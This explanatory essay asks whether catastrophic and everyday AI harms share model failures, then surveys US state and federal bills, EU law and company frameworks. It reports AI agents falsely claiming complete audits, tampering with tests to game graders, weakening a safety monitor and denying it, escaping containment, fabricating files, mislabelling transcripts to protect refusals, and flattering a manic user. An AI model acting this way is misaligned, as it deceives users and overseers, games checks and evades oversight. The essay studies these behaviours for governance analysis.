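# Do catastrophic and everyday AI harms share the same underlying model failures?

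## What would it mean for two harms to share a model failure?

Laws and proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) often sort its harms by size. One set of rules deals with catastrophic harm, typically a single incident that causes dozens of deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Other rules, usually under other authorities, deal with everyday harm, which affects individual users, consumers or bystanders and falls below that scale, though it can include single deaths. Whether this division follows a technical boundary depends partly on whether the two kinds of harm share model failures. A model failure is a tendency of the trained model to act against what its developer or user intended, rather than a fault in the product around it or bad intent in its user. Two authorities can work apart and miss little if the failures are separate, but if one failure can lead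 to harms of both sizes, a warning or repair in one area matters in the other.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who talked at length with ChatGPT during a manic episode that followed heavy drug use. When he asked whether he had "completed life", the chatbot replied that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". It also played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

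The other case concerns coding agents, which are models that plan and carry out long series of actions with software tools. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files for tasks such as auditing a billing service's security and deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or did not mention the skipped files. A developer who relied on such a report would wrongly believe that a safety check had taken place. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes a similar case from real work, in which an agent at OpenAI weakened a safety monitor and later denied it.

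These cases can be described as one fault or two. In both, a model gives someone a welcome falsehood. The patient hoped to hear that he was enlightened, and the developer hoped to hear that the audit was complete. But the chatbot went along with a belief that the user brought to it, while the agents made false claims about their own work. Smyth and colleagues separate overclaiming from flattery for this reason, since their prompts contained no opinion for the model to echo. Deciding whether the cases share a fault requires looking at their causes, which begin in training.

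### How developers make a chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. After pretraining, it has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any document in the voice of its author, whether a physician or a swindler, but it has no consistent tendency to help anyone.

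Developers then fine-tune the network on example conversations in which an assistant responds the way they want, such as by politely refusing dangerous requests.

The next stage is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. In the usual formulation, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chat model towards answers that scored well. The scores can reflect anything that swayed the human judges, including things they failed to notice. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*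 (Dragan, 2024) gives a hypothetical example. A user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks, where the score comes from an automatic grader instead of a model of human preferences. For programming, the grader may run tests on the code. Developers vary the order of the stages, repeat them, and increasingly use other AI models as judges, but in most accounts, model failures come from one or another of these stages.

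### Four failures

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their interests, but the word is used loosely. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of AI-associated delusions, notes that writers on the subject use it for all the behaviours the review lists: validating a belief, elaborating on it, gushing, and mirroring the user's mood.

Reward hacking is earning a high score, in training or on a task, by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the developer intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an early experiment in which people rewarded a system for grasping a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

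A model deceives someone when it causes them to believe something that the model itself represents as false, in a way that serves some end. A model that has lost track of which files it opened may therefore misinform a developer without deceiving them. Smyth and colleagues compare each report with the log of the agent's actions and do not infer intent, so they measure how many reports were misleading but not how many were deceptive.

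A weak refusal is a failure to reliably decline a harmful request, including over a long conversation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated a company founder who wanted to hide a payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working as an agent on his laptop, wrote to an investor without mentioning the payment and removed it from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board meeting minutes. The harmful aim was the user's, and the model failed to stick to its developer's rule against helping.

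### From a failure to a harm

Each of these failures is a propensity, meaning something a model tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with capability, which is what a model can do. The two need different mathematical models. In a standard model of test performance, the chance of success at a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b is the difficulty of the task and a is the sharpness of the transition, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a product of two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), rescaled so that its peak is 1. Here θ is the strength of a propensity, and success is likely only while θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For example, an agent can fail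 because it has too little risk aversion and acts recklessly, or because it has too much and doesn't act.

The limits on acceptable behaviour depend on the task, so a model's behaviour can go from useful to harmful without any change in the model. For example, a readiness to adopt the user's way of seeing things is useful when co-writing a fantasy novel but dangerous in a conversation with someone who is manic.

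Whether a propensity leads to harm also depends on the model's capability, its access to tools or people, the safeguards around it (filters, account checks, human review) and how exposed potential victims are. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, uses a simpler set of factors in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026): means, motive and opportunity. It asked whether agents inside four AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means, in this case the capability, to make it highly robust.

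Harm to a delusional user depends mostly on exposure, because flattering someone takes no rare skill. Shah and Morrin cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If a chatbot endorsed the delusions of one in a hundred of them, it would affect 5,600 people a week. Who those users are and how they use the chatbot also matter. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* treats the condition as an interaction between person, platform and context, and allows that people who are already unwell may be the ones who turn to intensive chatbot use.

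The tasks that Smyth and colleagues set show how much the harm from a single propensity can depend on the later links. One task was to write a sprint-planning brief, a plan of a software team's next few weeks of work. If an agent skips files there and claims otherwise, the team does some of its work in the wrong order. The same conduct in the audit of the billing service could leave a security hole open, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review did miss planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. If the same agent were checking the safeguards on a dangerous model, the possible loss would be larger still.

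The same failure can also do more harm in a more capable model. Dragan argued in 2024 that models were already learning goals that were not quite what people wanted, but that this had little effect because they could not yet pursue those goals well in unfamiliar situations. That limitation has since weakened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a technical restriction, but a model trained for very long tasks often kept looking for a way past it. OpenAI paused internal access to the model until it had built new safeguards.

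The size of a harm is therefore weak evidence about the failure behind it. The same propensity may lead to both small and vast harms, and harms of equal size may start from different propensities.

### Three senses of "shared"

Saying that two behaviours share a failure can mean that the same training pressure produces both, that the same mechanism inside the model underlies both, or that changing one behaviour changes the other. People confuse these claims, but each can be true without the others and needs its own evidence.

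The claim about training pressure is the easiest to make plausible. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, classes sycophancy as a kind of reward hacking. The reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the chat model exploits this by using agreement as a substitute for quality. Ngo and colleagues likewise list matching a supervisor's stated views among the ways a model might game its training. There is a similar account for coding agents. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports sampled from real programming sessions. They warn that an evaluator that credits a claimed success without checking the records rewards the report rather than the work. On this view, the chatbot and the agent both learned that appearing to do well is rewarded.

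The direct test of whether two harms share a model failure is to change the scoring and retrain. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses such an experiment on OpenAI's o3-mini models. With a weak grader that checked only whether code passed its tests, the model learned to tamper with the tests, and attempts to cheat rose to nearly 80%. A stronger grader penalised tampering, so that the way to score highly was to do the work honestly. For the opening pair, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with judges who verify what they read and one with judges who do not, and then measure how often each copy endorses delusions and files false audit reports. If both behaviours were less common in the carefully judged copy, that would support the claim that they share a failure. Finding that either was already as common before that stage of training, or that it persisted once training stopped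 rewarding it, would weaken the claim.

The explanation "training rewards appearances" is broad enough to fit almost any failure. Flattery may come from human raters who enjoyed it, and false reports from an automatic grader that did not check them against the log. Both grading processes reward appearances, but fixing one would not fix the other. This explanation is informative only when it specifies a particular grader or set of data.

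The claim about mechanism is about what happens inside the network as it runs. Each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers look for patterns in them that accompany a behaviour. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see how the output changes. *When the market asks no price* summarises two such studies of sycophancy. Wang and colleagues copied activations between runs to find where in the network the shift towards agreement arises. Shiromani and colleagues found that models can represent the correct answer internally but override it to agree with the user.

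That second finding suggests a test for the opening pair. If an agent that falsely reports a finished audit has an internal record that it skipped files, and suppressing the pattern behind sycophantic overrides also makes its reports more honest, that would be strong evidence of a common mechanism. If the agent's activations hold no trace of the skipped files, its false report looks more like forgetting than an override, and the resemblance to flattery is superficial. Finding a shared pattern without running the suppression experiment would be weak evidence, because the pattern might mark something incidental, such as a confident tone.

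The remaining claim, that changing one behaviour changes the other, requires no theory of why. It also has the most direct practical use, because developers need to know whether a fix for one behaviour will carry over to the other. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm, and scored how current models would have replied. Adding 100 earlier messages to the history raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and displays such as romantic attachment by about 6. It cut the rate at which models discouraged harm by about 4 points and had no detectable effect on sycophancy. So even within one kind of conversation, behaviours that a newspaper would report as a single problem did not all change together. Nor did models that did well on one behaviour always do well on another.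 Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, had the lowest rate of sycophancy, 9.9%, but discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, against 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

Experiments of this sort depend on good controls, and Lynch and colleagues kept nearly everything fixed. They asked models to judge whether another model had obeyed its operator, using transcripts in which that other model had plainly refused for ethical reasons. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label in 85.6% of calls when told that a truthful label would help train such refusals away. When the stated consequence was reversed and the transcripts were unchanged, it gave the false label in 16.7% of calls, which is good evidence that the consequence itself drove the answer. A stricter definition of obedience then cut false labels to 6.7%, but a count of false labels alone would have missed that the model now returned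 no usable label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to give one.

An intervention can also be so broad that it reduces two harms without showing that they share a cause. Training that makes a model more cautious about everything will reduce both flattery and false reports, along with plenty of harmless behaviour. A convincing experiment therefore tracks some unrelated behaviour that the intervention shouldn't change. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour causes many others. Sometimes improving a capability reduces bad behaviour. OpenAI found that its long-running model stayed aligned for longer when trained to remember instructions better, because part of what looked like wilfulness was forgetting.

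### The same name for different causes

"Deception" is the term most likely to mislead here, because it covers such varied behavior. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and scores each separately for overreach and for deception. Of these, 25 involved some of both. In its June progress report, METR (2026) gives examples for the deception scale that range from lying to users and erasing evidence to choosing a method because it is less likely to attract notice. These behaviors may not have a common origin.

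False claims of success can also come from different failures. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, one agent vouched for its final code although that version had never run. Another called its work validated one round after receiving the grader's feedback that the citations did not match. The first agent had not checked its work, whereas the second already had evidence against its claim. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that encountered a broken tool and fabricated the missing file. All three are false claims of success, but a remedy for the first, such as making the agent run its code before reporting, would not obviously fix the others.

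The same habit affects public discussion of incidents. After several AI systems reached the open internet during tests in 2026, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, while tests by Anthropic and Meta had been connected to the internet by accident. In Martin's view, the common failure was a lack of monitoring, which is a gap in safeguards rather than a property of the models.

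According to Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI does not know whether the agents that weakened its safety monitor failed to grasp why monitoring matters or have a specific propensity to evade it. The company plans to compare matched pairs of tasks, rerun the agents from the same point, and examine their activations. If the agents drop other requirements as readily as monitoring, a general failure to respect instructions would be the better explanation, and the case would have more in common with a botched office task than its connection to safety monitoring suggests.

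## Where do laws and companies draw the line?

American law has no single boundary between catastrophic and everyday AI harm. Statutes and bills separate the two by the severity of the harm, by the stage of a model's life at which a rule applies, or by the kind of regulatory work involved, such as auditing or incident reporting. These tests can classify the same rule differently. For example, a ban on training chatbots to flatter their users concerns an everyday harm, so a severity test would let states regulate it. But states could lose that power under a test based on stage, because the ban also concerns how developers train models.

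### Severity

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, and later bills follow its definitions closely. Under the statute, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

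- by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model), lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

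The number of victims is therefore only part of the test. If a faulty update to a medical chatbot led sixty patients to take a fatal dose in one week, the toll would pass the threshold, but bad advice is not a listed pathway, and the listed crimes do not include negligent killing. Flattery meets neither the threshold nor the pathway requirement. The chatbot that encouraged a manic man's delusions affected one person, and if thousands of such conversations ended badly, each would probably count as a separate incident and none would follow a listed pathway. A weak refusal could count if the model gives someone expert help with a pathogen, but it does not count if the same model gives someone else a method of suicide.

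SB 53 also covers only frontier models, which are those whose developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train them, including later fine-tuning. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network and D is the number of word fragments in the training text. For Qwen3.5-9B, the small model that rarely discouraged harm in the delusion tests, N is about 9 billion. Its developer would have needed about 1,850 trillion fragments to reach the threshold, far more than developers are known to use, so the law doesn't cover such a model however it behaves.

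New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take much the same approach as California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together for their focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They differ mostly in procedure. Illinois requires outside audits, a requirement that legislators in California and New York dropped from their bills before they became law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

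The main attempt to bring this approach into federal law is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the bill keeps the single-incident requirement and the thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons pathway and replaces California's test of whether the model's help was "expert-level" with a test of whether that help was publicly available elsewhere.

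The bill sorts developers into tiers by revenue and by spending on AI over three years. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also write a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and over $10 billion in AI spending must retain a licensed outside organisation to continuously assess whether their precautions are adequate. An official in the Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

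### When deception becomes a reportable incident

Frontier laws also define critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the government. SB 53 lists four kinds. Theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its adjustable numbers) and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth concerns deception and requires no injury.

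The deception clause applies only when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has a clause with the same conditions.

Most of the deception in the previous section would not meet these conditions. "Developer" here means the company that trained the model, so a software developer who receives a false audit report counts only as a user. The simulated founder's agent that hid a payment doesn't qualify either, because it deceived an investor rather than the developer and did so in a test. The closest match is the OpenAI agent that weakened a safety monitor during real work and later denied it. Whether OpenAI would have to report such a case depends on whether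 the denial was a technique for subverting the monitor and whether the episode demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

That last condition is hard to apply because it requires a judgement about what small deceptions indicate, which OpenAI has not settled for its own agents. Yet the developer has to make this judgement first, usually before outsiders know that anything has happened. If it decides that the risk did not increase, the clause does not require it to report, and the government may never see the record that could have shown whether the decision was right.

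An earlier federal draft defined incidents differently. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its definition of a critical safety incident has no deception clause, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out. But it includes any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, whether or not the failure causes injury or increases catastrophic risk. Read broadly, the definition could cover the weakened monitor and perhaps a weak refusal, since refusing dangerous requests is one way developers reduce risk.

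| | SB 53 (California) | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July summary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the deaths or damage come from a single incident? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Help with weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help with the same weapons that is not publicly available | The same, plus cyber weapons |
| Loss of control as a reportable incident | Only with death or bodily injury | With or without injury | No injury requirement mentioned |
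| Model deceives its developer | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not listed | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

The June draft omits the words "single incident", which could matter for harms that build up slowly, because deaths across many separate events could add up to more than 50. But those deaths would still have to follow a listed pathway, so deaths resulting from a long series of conversations with vulnerable users would not count.

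### Stage

The June draft also proposed a different boundary between federal and state power, based on whether a law regulates the development of AI or its deployment and use. Section 121, a federal preemption provision, would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. State laws on deploying or using AI would have remained in force, along with generally applicable laws and the remedies that state courts already offer.

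This test depends on the meaning of "development," which the draft defines as "the acts performed or directed by a developer" before a model's deployment. These acts include choosing training or fine-tuning objectives, carrying out the training, and deciding whether the model meets safety or capability thresholds for release. The definition applies regardless of the model's size or the severity of a possible harm. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model counts as the developer of the new version. A small company that adapts a downloaded model into a companion for teenagers would therefore be a developer, and a state law aimed specifically at how it adapted the model would be void.

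All four model failures arise at least partly during training, so the stage test fits them poorly. A state could fine a company whose chatbot had encouraged a user's delusions, because the conversation took place after deployment. But it could not require the company to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a training signal, even if those ratings had probably caused the flattery.

Existing laws do not divide neatly by stage either. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state AI laws put duties on both developers and deployers, or require risk assessments before deployment for systems that employers will later use. A law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would be fairly safe under the June draft. The law's status would be less clear if complying meant changing how a model is trained or tested before release.

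The sponsors' own reading of the draft shows how broadly development could be interpreted. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the sponsors expected the draft to "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. An FAQ from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) names two more California laws. AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, plainly concerns development. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark images, audio and video. The FAQ lists SB 942 as partly preempted, even though that duty depends on how many people use a product and applies to the product's output.

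The draft also has two definitions of "deploy". For most purposes, a company deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party. In the preemption section, section 121, it only has to make the model available for use. Read literally, this covers a company that gives its own engineers an unreleased agent. States could then regulate how companies use such agents internally, the setting in which OpenAI's agents weakened their monitor. The drafters may not have intended this.

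### Regulatory function

When Obernolte and Trahan turned their draft into the FRONTIER Act in July, they replaced the stage test. Section 9 would limit the states only in areas of oversight that the federal law covers. The bill's summary lists these areas as transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, third-party auditing and independent verification, and incident reporting. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in those areas, but they would keep generally applicable laws, rules about deployment and use, laws protecting minors, and rules for their own purchase and use of AI.

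The change would matter for rules about training. A state law on training data, such as AB 2013, has little to do with catastrophic risk, so it appears to fall outside section 9. The June draft would have displaced it. A state could probably also require developers to test models for sycophancy towards children before release. Under the June draft, that requirement would have looked like a rule about development.

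But it is unclear from the summary whether "catastrophic-risk" describes only transparency or all of the listed functions. If it describes all of them, a state could still require developers to report cases in which a chatbot encouraged an adult to commit suicide. If it describes only transparency, that requirement might count as incident reporting, which states could not impose.

Section 9 also had no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that it would permanently limit what states could do. The bill would concentrate power within the federal government as well. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on that ground. A consumer-protection agency that found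 signs of such a risk would have to persuade the Secretary to act.

### What the states would keep

Both the June draft and the July bill would leave most everyday harm to existing state laws. State attorneys general enforce consumer-protection laws, which forbid unfair and deceptive business practices, and wrote to AI companies about sycophantic chatbots in December 2025. Product-liability law lets injured people sue over a defective product or a missing warning. Neither kind of law requires 50 victims. A court hearing a product-liability case may examine how a company trained its model, because that can help show whether the product was defective.

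Chatbot laws are more specific. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Operators must also remind users they know are minors to take breaks and that they are talking to a machine. An operator could add a filter or a notice without changing the model, and a law that demands only this clearly regulates use. If filters proved inadequate and only retraining worked, a state would be closer to regulating development.

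Members of Congress had also introduced five major chatbot proposals by June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so everyday harm is not inherently a state matter. The preemption proposals leave it to the states because their sponsors chose to regulate something else.

### Washington in December 2026

No federal statute yet draws any of these lines. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then tried to restrain the states with an executive order in December 2025. CSIS reports that the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can lead to lawsuits and conditions on some grants, but it does not by itself repeal a state law.

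In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a statute preempting state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while preserving some state authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Because that test is based on the burden a law imposes, it would not by itself sort laws by the severity of the harm they address or the stage of a model's life they cover.

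The administration's attitude to the most capable models changed that spring. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered requiring government review before release, then settled on a voluntary scheme in June. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release.

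In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that Senate negotiators were working on. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two weeks later, the talks had stopped. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat working with him, said the committee would not act before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement on the bill.

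The FRONTIER Act did not advance far either. It had six sponsors, three from each party, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In the sponsors' announcement, Representative Scott Peters presented it as an alternative to different rules in every state (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

Support for that aim has since weakened. In November Trahan revised the bill, and on 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the act would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".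 A federal floor is a minimum standard that states can exceed. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, also said that the bill leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

By 4 December there was a full discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the MONITOR Act, that would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues found that neither these nor Trahan's revised bill would preempt stronger state laws. All three would still give the most advanced models a separate regulator, newly created in the Commerce Department, with power to block dangerous models, but its authority would no longer exclude that of the states. If it were unclear whether a failure was catastrophic or everyday, both the federal government and the states could act on it.

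The SAFE AI Act would go further than the others. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, this liability is based on what the model did, which is closer to the idea of a model failure than a count of deaths. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

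Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill the current Congress does not pass will lapse then and have to be reintroduced. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined the revised bill. Any new law will also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. So far, only legislators' proposals have shifted from a federal ceiling to a federal floor, and that shift could still be reversed.

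### The European Union

The EU's AI Act divides oversight mainly by what a company supplies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other products. National authorities supervise most AI systems, which are finished products such as a tool for sorting job applications. The heaviest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models.

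Systemic risk in EU law is broader than catastrophic risk in American laws. It includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and large-scale manipulation, and CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, lists harmful manipulation as a risk to assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also lists a model's propensities, including a tendency to deceive, as possible sources of systemic risk to consider. SB 53 mentions deception only as a kind of incident.

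Manipulation also falls on the other side of the EU division. The Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, even to a single person. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing that prohibition. So the same tendency in a model could fall to the AI Office as a systemic risk and to a national authority as a prohibited practice.

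The division between models and systems is hard to apply to chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the same company makes both. The Act already lets the AI Office supervise a system whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. In November 2025, the Commission proposed making the AI Office the only supervisor of most such systems, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal also gave the office responsibility for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

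Under that proposal, the AI Office would see both how a company trained its model and the complaints about its chatbot. If the chatbot began to flatter people who were unwell, the office could examine the cause and the effect together. But a start-up that built a companion app on the same model would remain under a national authority. Which authority was responsible would then depend on who made the product, and two authorities could encounter the same model failure in different apps.

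### Company frameworks

Companies drew a severity line before legislators did. CSIS describes the frontier laws as the result of governments and companies influencing each other. Twenty companies signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Anthropic later published a transparency framework for legislators to use. Anthropic has also proposed a federal bill with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

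Companies' thresholds can be much higher. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which governs how the company tests for and responds to its most serious risks, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability becomes a "tracked category", with formal tests and required safeguards, only if it meets further conditions, including that the harm be plausible, measurable, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In that version, the tracked categories were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

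The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk category. OpenAI removed it in 2025 and said it would deal with the risk by other means, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. The harm from persuasive AI usually builds up over many conversations, and people can often correct it later, so it fits poorly in a framework designed for sudden or irreversible disasters. Since the change, however, test results for persuasion no longer trigger required safeguards.

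Google DeepMind made the opposite choice five months later, in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. Two leading companies thus put much the same ability on opposite sides of the line in the same year. This is fairly good evidence that the line reflects judgements about scale, measurement and remedy, and that the technology does not determine where it falls.

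Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also focuses on catastrophic risk. Its 2025 versions set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic handles harms such as self-harm and fraud largely through its usage policies and the safeguards that enforce them. The division is less strict in practice than in these documents, because Anthropic trains the model to avoid both kinds of harm and can use the same classifiers, or automatic filters, against different kinds of request.

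These frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, so they suit the risks from weapons better than those from flattery. A test can show whether a model knows enough to help someone make a pathogen, but a model can flatter people constantly without approaching any threshold. Even DeepMind's manipulation category mainly covers a powerful ability that someone might misuse. A chatbot that agrees too readily with a vulnerable person may have no such ability, and there may be no one misusing it.

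## Why do models flatter users, and can flattery lead to something worse?

Flattery takes no dangerous ability, but it could still matter for catastrophic risk if the training that produces it also produces worse conduct, or if the model flatters someone very powerful. Most explanations of flattery start with the stage of training in which people compare answers.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

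Suppose a user claims that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon and asks a chatbot to say more. One answer agrees and elaborates, and another corrects the mistake. Developers show human judges many such pairs and fit a reward model to their choices. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). If judges choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the fitted score for that answer is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

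The developer then trains the chat model to produce higher-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) expresses this goal as maximising the average of r − (1/β) × KL, where r is an answer's score, KL measures how far the model's mix of answers has moved from the old one, and β sets how hard training pushes for a higher score. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr). If only two answers are possible and the agreeing one scores 0.20 higher, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20β).

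Take a model that agreed with the false claim 20% of the time before this stage:

| β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 20 | 55 | 93% |

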